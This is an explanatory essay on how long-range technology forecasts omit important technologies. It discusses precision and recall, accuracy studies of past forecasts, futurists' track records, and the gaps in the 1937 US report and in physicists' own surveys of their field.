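# What long-range technology forecasts leave out, and what that means for forecasts of AI

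## What counts as an omission in a technology forecast?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials, techniques and processes people will invent, when they will invent them, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. This is roughly the definition in the National Research Council's *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* (2010), a chapter of a US report on disruptive technologies. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, but forecasting became a discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its armed forces. Armed forces still have the clearest use for it. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, point out that a major weapons programme commonly takes about twenty years from concept to first operation,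 so its planners have to guess early what technology will exist at the end.

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it is about. There is no agreed definition of how long the horizon must be for a forecast to count as long-range, according to the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, sets the minimum at ten years, and Kott and Perconti set it at eleven. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, considered horizons of ten to fifty years.

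Most long-range forecasts take one of four forms. An expert list records what one or more specialists expect; the best-known example is the table of 100 likely innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in *The Year 2000* in 1967. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the processing power of computer chips, assuming that whatever has driven it so far will continue to do so. A scenario is a story about one possible future, usually one of a set, and its writers need not think it likely.

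Gordon and Helmer's survey shows how the entries on a forecast list get chosen. Working at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, they approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The respondents sat on six panels (science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons), and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The first questionnaire asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The experimenters cut the replies down to 49 items. In the next round, the panel estimated how probable each item was in each of several periods, and the experimenters worked out the year by which each respondent gave it an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to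 1988. The panel now had a reasonable consensus on ten items. From the other 39, the experimenters picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing. Their published chart for this panel has 31 entries.

So the search for candidates happened almost entirely in the first round, and the later rounds refined the dates and wording. A technology that nobody proposed in response to that opening question had little chance of being added later.

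### Precision and recall

An omission, or false negative, is a technology that became important by a forecast's target date but that the forecast did not mention. A false positive is a technology that the forecast said would arrive by that date but that did not. Kott and Perconti consider omissions just as serious as false positives, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy has it. However, they did not count omissions in their own study, and they say the rest of the field's literature does not count them either.

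Two fractions go with the two errors:

- Precision = statements in the forecast that came true ÷ all statements in the forecast.
- Recall = important technologies that arrived and that the forecast had mentioned ÷ all important technologies that arrived.

Suppose a forecast lists 100 items, and 45 of them have arrived by its target date. Its precision is 0.45, and it has 55 false positives. Without seeing the forecast, a panel then names the 60 most important technologies of the period, and 30 of them turn out to be on the forecast's list. The forecast's recall is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.50, and the other 30 technologies are its omissions.

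The counts of 45 and 30 differ because they come from two lists written by different people. In textbook uses of these fractions, such as testing a spam filter, the same hits count in both because there is only one set of messages. Here, the panel either thought 15 of the 45 arrivals were too minor to name or covered them in the same entry as another arrival.

The precision figure has a real precedent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 items on a five-point scale, from remarkable success to "What were they thinking?". By average grade, about 45% of the items were accurate. The exercise produced no recall figure, because the experts graded only the items they were given and didn't make a list of their own.

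Precision is hard to measure. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had happened. They agreed about "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" but disagreed about new techniques for keeping fit, which could mean many things. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator isn't fixed by the forecasters' own list. Someone has to list the developments afterwards, and the result depends on who writes the list and how finely they divide it. "Computers" can be one entry or twenty. The table below keeps the invented forecast the same and changes only the panel's list.

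| The panel's list | Entries | Found in the forecast | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first drawn up | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| "Computers" becomes twenty entries; the forecast's one entry earns credit for all of them | 79 | 49 | 0.62 |
| "Computers" becomes twenty entries; the forecast's one entry earns credit for one | 79 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Physicians join the panel and add twenty medical entries, two of them in the forecast | 80 | 32 | 0.40 |

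A recall of 0.50 therefore means very little without the list behind it. Two forecasts are comparable on recall only if somebody has held both against the same list, covering the same period. (The division of the forecast's own list matters too, if less. Kahn and Wiener entered human hibernation twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, and so collected two false positives for what is arguably one bad idea.)

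Counting omissions requires a unit, and the most workable one is the category of artefact, meaning a kind of made thing, including software and services, grouped by what it does or how it works. Antibiotics are a category, and so are chat assistants. A forecaster who expected antibiotics but did not name a particular drug has omitted nothing. The two ways of grouping can give different counts. Lasers are one category when grouped by how they work, but several when grouped by what they do: eye surgery, printing, cutting cloth, playing compact discs and carrying telephone calls. A forecast might include some of these uses and omit the rest. No general rule determines which grouping is right, so whoever compiles the list can only choose one and keep to it.

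It would be unfair to count topics that a forecaster openly set aside as omissions. Kott and Perconti left nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the set of old forecasts they examined, along with anything purely naval or airborne, and Gordon and Helmer confined themselves to six topics to keep the work manageable. It would be just as unfair to fault an extrapolation of chip speeds for leaving out other technologies. Recall is a sensible measure only for forecasts that claim to survey a field.

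### Never mentioned, or mentioned badly

Complaints that forecasters "missed" a technology run together four different situations.

A forecast can omit a technology by never mentioning it. Critics of a 1937 US government report on coming inventions usually have this kind of omission in mind.

Some forecasts describe a technology only by its function, stating what a device will do but not how it will do it. Gordon and Helmer's science panel expected a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval", and their automation panel expected automatic libraries that look up and reproduce copy. A generous reader could take these as forecasts of the World Wide Web and search engines, while a strict reader would see only a large computer in a library. Muehlhauser (2019) notes that "wide access" might mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and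 that the forecast comes true in a different decade for each. Still, a reader in 1964 who took the entry seriously could have planned around it.

One kind of omission is a technology that the forecaster mentions but underrates. The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected many such cases. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, he recalls that before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few computers would satisfy world demand, and that the *New York Times* reported the transistor on an inside page, in its radio column, and suggested it might help make better hearing aids. He treats the scepticism about computers as understandable, since the machine people knew had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and few people would have wanted one. According to the National Research Council's chapter on methods, early forecasters also underrated the personal computer, the mobile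 phone and the internet, because they did not imagine how falling prices and growing networks of users would together make them more valuable.

Rejecting a technology outright counts as a forecast, not an omission. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running one at 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Assessors can mark a denial wrong just as they can a promise, but they have nothing to mark when a forecast doesn't mention a technology. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include a few denials, for example that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020.

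A forecast can mention a technology but omit its main use. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points that no wire could join. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies, and did not plan to broadcast to the public. When others proposed broadcasting, one man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company, at first declined to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the optical cables of the early 1990s, which depend on lasers, carried nearly 1.5 million. Kahn and Wiener did list communication among the uses of lasers in 1967.

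In the strict sense, a forecast omits only the technologies it never mentions, and whether judges use this definition or a broader one makes a large difference to the measured recall. Suppose that, of the 30 matches in the invented forecast, eight are bare functional descriptions, six are entries whose importance the forecasters badly underrated, and four lack the use that made the technology matter. A judge who accepts only the remaining 12 gets a recall of 0.20, compared with 0.50 under the strict definition. Kott and Perconti's assessors had a similar difficulty with half-right statements and gave them partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing the same for recall would probably be more honest than either extreme, though the judges would have more to argue about.

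Failures that are not omissions in the strict sense can still do harm. The National Research Council's committee blames the misjudged markets for computers and phones for enormous business losses. The distinction is still useful because readers can return to an entry, however poor, and correct it as prices fall or new uses appear, but nothing prompts them to look for a technology that has no entry.

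### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Forecasters cannot cover omissions by widening date ranges or lowering probabilities, because those changes apply only to outcomes they have named. The National Research Council's *Reducing Forecasting Ignorance and Bias* (2010), another chapter of the report on disruptive technologies, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance, terms it adapts from a 1992 article by Faber and colleagues. Under risk, forecasters think they know the probabilities of the outcomes. Under uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but do not know the probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot name the outcomes.

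The 1964 panel's date for reliable weather forecasts falls somewhere between risk and uncertainty, because the panel had named the outcome and put rough odds on it, but the middle half of its answers spanned about sixteen years. A less confident panel would have given a wider range, but widening the ranges on the chart would not have added a technology that was missing from it. Omissions therefore count as ignorance. This holds for the reader even if the forecast's author knew of the technology and left it off, because the reader still has no outcome to attach a probability to.

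Ignorance is a broader idea than omission. Rosenberg uses the word for the eventual uses of the laser and the computer because, even though both already existed, decision-makers had nothing like an informative probability distribution over those uses. A forecaster can therefore name a technology, and so not omit it, without knowing what it will be used for.

The National Research Council's committee also distinguishes closed ignorance, in which people cannot or will not recognise that some outcomes are unknown to them, from open ignorance, in which they admit it. Gordon and Helmer admitted theirs. They divided future events into the expected and the unexpected, and wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs. Admitting this was to their credit, but their chart still left those breakthroughs out.

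How an omission could have been avoided depends on who was ignorant. The committee describes personal ignorance, where one forecaster lacks information that others have, and communal ignorance, where a whole group lacks it, either because its members think alike or because nobody has yet done the research. It usually advises bringing in more varied people. That can work when a specialist outside the group already knows about the technology, but it cannot work in the same way when nobody has conceived of it. A count of omissions does not distinguish between these cases.

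## What do accuracy scores say about omissions?

Researchers who evaluate old technology forecasts almost always measure precision. They extract the statements from a document and check whether each one came true. Measuring recall requires starting from a list of technologies that arrived, which none of the main scoring studies did. Published scores range from 3% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from the scoring rules.

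### What the main studies found

The 45% score for Kahn and Wiener's table comes from Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). An item passed if the eight judges' grades averaged 2 or lower, where 1 meant a remarkable success, 2 a good prediction that had come true and 3 something that might still happen. An item could therefore pass with four 1s and four 3s, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the entries. Muehlhauser treats this as a real forecast, because they also gave odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour of 25 "less likely" innovations, and must have thought the main 100 more likely than those.

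Two studies by one American consultancy were stricter about dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense that analysed 300 technology forecasts. A forecast counted as successful if its event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with horizons of eleven years or more.

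*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Its client, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Gordon and Helmer's survey and Kahn and Wiener's book. The consultancy extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy, and could establish the outcomes of 435. About 35% of those succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts was similar, at 37% (47 of 128).

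Kott and Perconti found a far higher average score, 0.76. They took 81 statements about the technology of ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. At least four of the scientists judged each statement independently. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing verdict, giving special consideration to the experts who knew the field best.

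The Japanese government has run Delphi surveys on science and technology about every five years since 1970, and later rounds have included assessments of earlier ones. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (IFENG, 2011), from a Japanese research institute, gives results for the first five surveys, each assessed about twenty years later. Assessors judged between 10% and 28% of the topics fully realised, or between 64% and 84% when partly realised topics are included. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and Sukharev, 2026) tested the Japanese surveys' transport forecasts and found frequent errors in the medium term.

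| Study | What it scored | Horizon | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Average grade of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | Technology forecasts | Short, medium and long | Event within ±30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 128 of them on technology | 10 years or more | Event within ±30% of the horizon | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
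| Kott and Perconti | 81 military statements | About 20–30 years | Working system somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| IFENG | Topics from five Delphi surveys | Judged after about 20 years | Full or partial realisation | 10–28% full, 64–84% with partial |

### Why the scores differ so much

Some scoring rules are based on whether a technology exists and others on whether people use it. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti scored only existence. They counted a statement as entirely true if by 2020 any technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, had the system on sale, or was using it, even experimentally. They reasonably wanted to score the technology separately from the politics, because armies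 often don't field a new weapon until they need it in a war.

Adoption is harder to forecast and harder to assess. IFENG found that topics about the spread of a technology were difficult to mark because spread depends on social conditions, and that assessors often settled for "partly realised". HSE, a Moscow university, quotes Sukharev on why the transport experts so often went wrong in the medium term. He suggests they may have had trouble telling which of several similar solutions would win commercially, as with battery cars and hydrogen fuel cell cars. Choosing wrongly between technologies they knew about would lower their adoption score, even though their list omitted nothing.

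Recall is the share of technologies that became important that a forecast included, so it can't be measured by checking whether the predicted technologies exist. A forecast full of working prototypes that nobody uses could score very well with Kott and Perconti's assessors and still include few of the technologies people came to depend on.

Date rules matter just as much. Mullins calculated how often a blind guess would succeed under the 30% rule. The calculation assumes that an event is equally likely in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) plus the largest date error left after the removal of outliers (23 years). For a horizon of *t* years:

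chance of success = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t*) ÷ 59

At ten years, the permitted window is 7 years wide and the chance is 12%. At thirty years, the window is 19 years wide and the chance is 32%. The chance averages 21% across all horizons from 1 to 36 years. A success rate means very little without its margin, because a margin of 10% would lower that average to 8% and a margin of 100% would raise it to 60%.

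Under the 30% rule, a forecast also counts as wrong if the technology arrives too early. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers scoring the forecasts suspected that they had misread the forecast in such cases, which is quite possible. Kott and Perconti, by contrast, gave full marks to anything available by 2020.

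A technology that arrives earlier than forecast is not an omission, because the forecast named it. In Mullins's tables, 152 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis succeeded, but 236 described something that happened at some point, so 84 had the right event and the wrong date. These figures cover all subjects, not just technology, but they suggest that forecasters can score badly when dates count and still have a much better record of naming what will happen.

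Partial credit can change a score even more. In 2009, assessors marked 10% of the topics in Japan's fifth survey, set in 1991, as fully realised and another 58% as partly realised, so the survey was 10% or 68% right, depending on whether partly realised topics count. Kott and Perconti's statements score 0.76 on average, 0.81 if any statement at least half true counts as a hit, and 0.89 if a statement only has to point to a line of research that had advanced and was still being funded.

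Assessors also differ over which statements to mark. Kott and Perconti dropped those they considered too vague, such as "growing role of information". Albright's panel graded every statement in the table. Mullins rejected only eight forecasts at the outset but gave no verdict on more than 300 others, for lack of time or good enough information. If an author had written that a technology might become available given enough progress, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain assertion that it would, whereas Mullins's rules did not count statements with "may" or "could" as forecasts and left them out. A count of omissions would need its own rule for hedged statements, probably a more generous one, since even a hedged sentence brings the technology to the reader's attention.

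Correctly predicting that something won't happen raises precision but can't raise recall, because recall counts only developments that arrived. Kott and Perconti's list includes both a denial of laser weapons and a statement that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy another aircraft. The two come from different authors, and the pool is almost certain to get credit for one of them. Kott and Perconti also cite a thirty-year forecast of mental health care that was 72% accurate, in which half of the 18 scenarios were things the forecasters expected not to happen.

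All these scores also give trivial and important items the same weight. The fifth Japanese survey had few fully realised topics, but IFENG notes that those few all had high importance ratings. The first survey had more, yet most of its important topics remained unrealised. The first survey did better by a simple count, but a reader who cared about the important technologies might well prefer the fifth.

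### Are longer forecasts less accurate?

Fye et al. found that longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Mullins found no such effect of horizon, with 34% of forecasts succeeding at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond twenty.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fye et al. compared long horizons with short and medium ones, whereas Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years. If accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off, both are right about the trend. The levels still differ, 14% against roughly 35%, which is harder to explain because the same consultancy did both studies with the same rule. Mullins also included other subjects, but that does not explain the gap, because the technology forecasts did slightly better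 than average. The choice of documents may explain it. Open Philanthropy selected its 17 documents partly for analytical rigour, and Fye et al., according to Kott and Perconti, discarded the few forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead.

Equal success rates also don't mean equal skill in Mullins's comparison, because the permitted window grows with the horizon. At ten years, forecasters succeeded 34% of the time, and a blind guess would have succeeded 12% of the time. Beyond twenty years, forecasters succeeded 37% of the time, and a blind guess would have succeeded between 23% (at 21 years) and 38% (at 36 years) of the time. Mullins's benchmark of 21% is an average over all horizons, so it doesn't show this change. The model of guessing is crude, but under it the forecasters' advantage over chance shrinks a great deal at longer horizons.

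Neither study can show how recall changes with the horizon, but there is reason to expect it to change differently from precision. As time passes, more entries on an old list can come true, but more developments missing from the list can also appear. If assessors ignored dates, precision could therefore rise over time while recall fell.

### Information and physical technologies

The most consistent finding in this literature is that forecasters do better on technologies that handle information than on those that act on the physical world. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright's judges considered about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which include health, materials, defence and aerospace. The four best-graded forecasts were all about computers, communication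 or lasers, while the four worst included mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

Kott and Perconti found the same gap in a different sample. Their 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the other 43, about weapons, protection and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Category averages ranged from 0.95 for sensing down to 0.50 for weapons aimed at targets in direct view. If a half-true statement counts as a hit, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times (*P* = 0.0044). If it counts as a miss, a gap this large would arise about once in 29 times (*P* = 0.035). The gap is statistically significant either way, but the strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the cut-off. Fye et al. also report better accuracy for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, but say their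 data do not show why.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for some time. A forecaster who expected those trends to continue could name applications that needed nothing else, such as the pervasive use of computers in business. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap in their own results "far from obvious" and suggest only that the technologies probably differ in nature and maturity.

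Kahn and Wiener's 80% score in computing means that most of what they predicted about computers came true. The judges never considered what was missing from the table. The good score could even mislead readers, since a field that produces many new things gives a forecaster more to miss.

Albright advises looking for sustained trends. In Mullins's comparison of methods, forecasts from quantitative trends did succeed more often than those from expert opinion (48% against 16%), but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, so the expert rate mostly measures the accuracy of that one report. Mullins's conclusion that every method beat a blind guess doesn't follow from the test, which could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. A failure to show that is not evidence that the method was better. With outliers removed, the experts' success rate was 17%,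 below the guesser's 21%.

Fye et al. separate whether a forecast event happened at all from whether its date was right, a distinction that matters more for omissions. In their sample, expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that had happened at some time, while quantitative methods were best at the date. If that held generally, experts would be better at listing what is coming, and trends at dating it. But in Mullins's figures, trends also did better at predicting what would happen. Among the forecasts left after trimming, 52 of 78 from quantitative trends described something that happened, compared with 19 of 58 from experts. Even so, a trend can only extend a series that somebody already measures. Forecasters who follow Albright's advice will probably raise their precision, but it won't help them list a technology that has no series yet.

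### Karnofsky and Luu on the record of futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Dan Luu, a software engineer, have both examined the records of past futurists, and they disagree about how good those records are. Karnofsky wanted to answer a common objection to forecasts of advanced AI, that nobody has ever been able to say anything useful about the distant future. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Of the predictions that looked thirty years or more ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been. Karnofsky found many of Asimov's correct predictions impressive and most of Heinlein's either obvious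 or hard to interpret, and he called the overall record "fine".

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and thought all of them had done badly. Several had written too vaguely to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% for a 1998 book. Ray Kurzweil got 7%, and Michio Kaku got 3% for roughly the first half of a 1997 book. Luu blames their shallow grasp of the subjects, their habit of extending exponential trends in everything and their failure to learn from earlier mistakes. He contrasts them with people who knew their field well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who earned 4.5 points for nine predictions made in 2004.

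Much of the disagreement is about how to score predictions. A widely repeated claim puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu went back to the Wikipedia list behind that claim and arrived at 7%. Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu assess. Karnofsky relied on earlier assessments that sorted Kurzweil's predictions into true, weakly true, undecided, weakly false and false. He grouped the weakly true with the true and judged the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that a prediction that is not fully true is false as written.

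Luu's reading is right for someone who wants to act on the details, and Karnofsky's is defensible for someone who only wants to know whether the general direction deserved attention. Their samples barely overlap, and both are weak. Karnofsky's covers three writers. Luu chose his successful predictors from memory, which he admits may introduce bias, and one of them, Yegge, was looking mostly five to ten years ahead. Neither has a benchmark, such as what well-informed people of the time would have said about the same questions, so whether a record counts as "fine" or "poor" depends partly on expectations.

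They provide little evidence about omissions. Arb's difficulty ratings give a writer credit for naming something surprising but don't account for the surprising things the writer left out. Luu comes a little closer to addressing omissions when he compares the real world with what it would look like if a forecaster's whole vision had come true. He also notes that several futurists praised worldwide just-in-time manufacturing without mentioning that it would be fragile, as many industries discovered from 2020 onwards. However, this omission is a consequence rather than a technology, and Luu mentions it only in passing.

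Luu's most useful example is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 out of 23 public bets. Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people with extravagant opinions. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until that change is already very likely. Caplan's record therefore has perfect precision but would leave out almost everything if used as a survey of coming technologies.

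### A rough look at omissions in Kott and Perconti's data

Kott and Perconti did not count false negatives, the important technologies that the forecasts missed. They call this perhaps "a far more profound limitation" of their study than the vague wording and the subjective verdicts, and they ask other researchers to address it. Their average score of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct statements, but it doesn't measure omissions. Nobody has counted the technologies that mattered to ground warfare by 2020, but the forecasts' recall, the share of those technologies they predicted, could be at most about 0.62 if there were 100 and about 0.21 if there were 300.

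Kott and Perconti's published totals do allow a comparison between the forecasters. The five sources contributed 14, 12, 16, 20 and 33 statements, or 95 in total, which Kott and Perconti reduced to 81 by merging similar ones. At least 67 of the 81 therefore came from only one source. A book by Michael O'Hanlon supplied the most, 33 of the 81, or 41%. Even if every failure were among the 48 statements that O'Hanlon's book did not supply, about 29 of those 48 would still have come true.

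None of this amounts to a recall figure. The pool contains minor items and a few denials, some statements are close variants of one another, and O'Hanlon may have mentioned some of the missing technologies too vaguely for Kott and Perconti to use. The pool also lacks whatever all five authors missed. But the small overlap suggests that each of them left out many developments that arrived by 2020 and that at least one other writer of the same decade had predicted in print.

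## Which technologies did past forecasts leave out?

The usual example of a forecast with large gaps is *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 388-page report that the US National Resources Committee published in the summer of 1937. Its research director, the sociologist William Ogburn, had already directed a study of social trends for President Hoover, according to Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). Time's *Whither Technology?* reports that President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word text on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

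### What the 1937 report covered

Ogburn wanted governments to plan for the social effects of inventions. He complained that highways were too narrow and cities badly laid out because nobody had foreseen the car's effects. A newspaper article of the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists the thirteen inventions that the committee wanted planning boards to study immediately: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol from coal, steep-flight aircraft and tray agriculture (growing crops in trays of nutrient solution). Old Magazine Articles' *Understanding Unemployment*, which summarises a magazine report from the same year, has nearly the same list and adds long-distance air travel.

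This is quite a good list of what was coming. At least seven of the thirteen mattered a great deal within 25 years: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber and television. (The most successful new fibres, such as nylon, did not come from cellulose.) Fax machines took longer, and tray agriculture is still a niche.

The committee also calculated average development times for 19 of the most useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. They took 24 years to get from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use, or 50 years in all. A forecaster who trusted that average and looked 25 years ahead would have concentrated on inventions built or patented by about 1912 and passed over almost anything that first appeared in the 1920s or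 1930s. The article doesn't say that the committee chose its thirteen this way, but most of them fit. Inventors had patented a cotton picker in 1850 and a television scanning disc in 1884.

### What Townes found missing

Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the maser and laser, used the report in a public lecture to illustrate how badly committees plan science. In *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, Townes (1993) credits the committee with stressing plant breeding, more efficient rotating machinery, synthetic petrol and synthetic rubber. But he says it "missed all the important new and most exciting things", including antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, computers and the laser.

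The evidence for these eight omissions is the word of Townes, who had read the report. The newspaper article confirms that television was in the report, but it is too short to show that radar was missing from a document of 450,000 words. It does give a reason for caution about the claim that computers were missing. According to the article, the photoelectric cell may be used "to read" and "to perform mathematical calculations", and it brings the automatic factory a step closer. At best, this describes some of what a computer does, not a general-purpose machine that follows a stored program, but somebody on the committee was evidently thinking about automatic calculation.

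Townes also wrongly includes genetic engineering among the technologies that arrived during the forecast period. He says the committee was looking 25 years ahead, which takes it to 1962, but biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. The committee therefore can't fairly be faulted for omitting it. The laser, first operated in 1960, does fall inside the period.

The table gives the early dates for each of the eight.

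| Technology | Early patent, paper or demonstration | First working version | State in June 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Hülsmeyer's ship detector, 1904; Watson-Watt's detection of an aircraft, 1935 | 1904 for ships, 1935 for aircraft | Existed |
| Rockets | Goddard's liquid-fuel rocket, 1926 | 1926 | Existed |
| Antibiotics | Fleming's paper on penicillin, 1929 | Crude extract, 1928–29 | Existed, but not as a usable drug |
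| Jet engines | Guillaume's patent, 1921; Whittle's patent application, 1930 | Whittle's test engine, April 1937 | Existed on a test bench |
| Computers | Babbage's design, 1837; Turing's paper and Zuse's patent application, 1936 | Zuse's Z3, 1941 | Designs only |
| Transistors | Lilienfeld's patent application, 1925 | Bell Labs, December 1947 | Design only |
| Nuclear energy | Szilard's patent application for a chain reaction, 1934; discovery of fission, December 1938 | Chicago reactor, 1942 | Idea only |
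| Lasers | Schawlow and Townes's paper, 1958 | Maiman's laser, 1960 | Did not exist |

Radar, rockets, penicillin and the jet engine therefore existed when the committee reported, and the other four did not. A looser test changes the result a good deal. If an earlier patent or design is enough, seven of the eight were available in 1937, leaving only the laser. (Einstein had described the physical effect behind the laser in 1917, but he did not propose a device.)

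Even the four technologies that existed would have been hard to pick out. Caltech, where Townes was a student, was developing rockets at the time but kept the work quiet because rockets were associated with science fiction. Fleming's penicillin had attracted little interest for eight years, until Howard Florey and his colleagues at Oxford took it up shortly after the report appeared. The US committee that Rosenberg describes still called the gas turbine impractical for aircraft in 1940, so if the 1937 committee had considered the jet engine, it might well have dismissed it as impractical too.

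The transistor was even harder to predict, because one of the best-placed people in the world to foresee it had considered the device and set it aside. Townes recalls that William Shockley of Bell Labs and a colleague tried to make an amplifier out of solid material early in the Second World War. The experiment failed, and Shockley told Townes that he had thought it was a great idea but supposed that it just didn't work. A few years later, two other physicists in the same laboratory got amplification more or less by accident. People at Bell Labs were also skeptical of computing. When the mathematician George Stibitz wheeled a rack of relays from one laboratory to another to show that it could calculate accurately, most people laughed.

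The committee could have listed nuclear energy as a possibility, though it could not have described how a reactor would work, since nobody had yet discovered fission. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had recently dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". But some engineers in government service evidently thought the goal deserved an experiment. Invention & Technology's *Secretly Going Nuclear* describes staff at a US government aeronautics laboratory secretly building an apparatus in the spring of 1938 to get energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. This was less than a year after the report and before the discovery of fission, and they had no workable method.

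Townes does not blame the committee. He thinks that few people at the time would have written a better report.

### What the physicists left out of their own surveys

Specialists also miss important advances in their own fields, so the omissions of 1937 can't be put down only to a broad committee judging fields its members did not know. American physicists survey their subject roughly once a decade, with specialists writing each part. In the 1980s Daniel Kleppner, an atomic physicist at MIT, joined one of these panels, the Brinkman committee, and prepared by reading what the previous survey had said about atomic physics. Kleppner (1991) recalls in *A Lesson in Humility* that apparently nobody on the earlier panel had noticed that the laser was about to revolutionise the field. The panel had also missed traps that hold a single particle, among other advances. Kleppner had been a member of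 that panel himself, as he discovered when he checked who had served on it.

The laser was more than a decade old by then, and everyone on the panel must have known of it, but they had not foreseen what it would do for their own experiments. As with Marconi and radio, they knew the technology but omitted its main use, and adding more specialists would not obviously have helped.

Kleppner then checked the Brinkman report, which was only about five years old. He lists eight things it had missed or underrated, some of which are techniques or devices. Physicists had learned to cool atoms with light to within a few millionths of a degree of absolute zero, and a fountain of such atoms had already given a signal 50 times sharper than the one in the best atomic clock. They had also made a transistor-like device that responds to a single electron. Several other items on the list are not technologies,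 such as a supernova that appeared in 1987 and the discovery of vast empty regions between galaxies.

Kleppner (1998), in *Physics in 50 Years*, calls a 1994 survey of atomic, molecular and optical physics about as up to date as possible. Yet the survey gave little hint of Bose-Einstein condensation in a gas, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one, and physicists produced it the following year. The survey also missed quantum computation, a hot topic within a couple of years.

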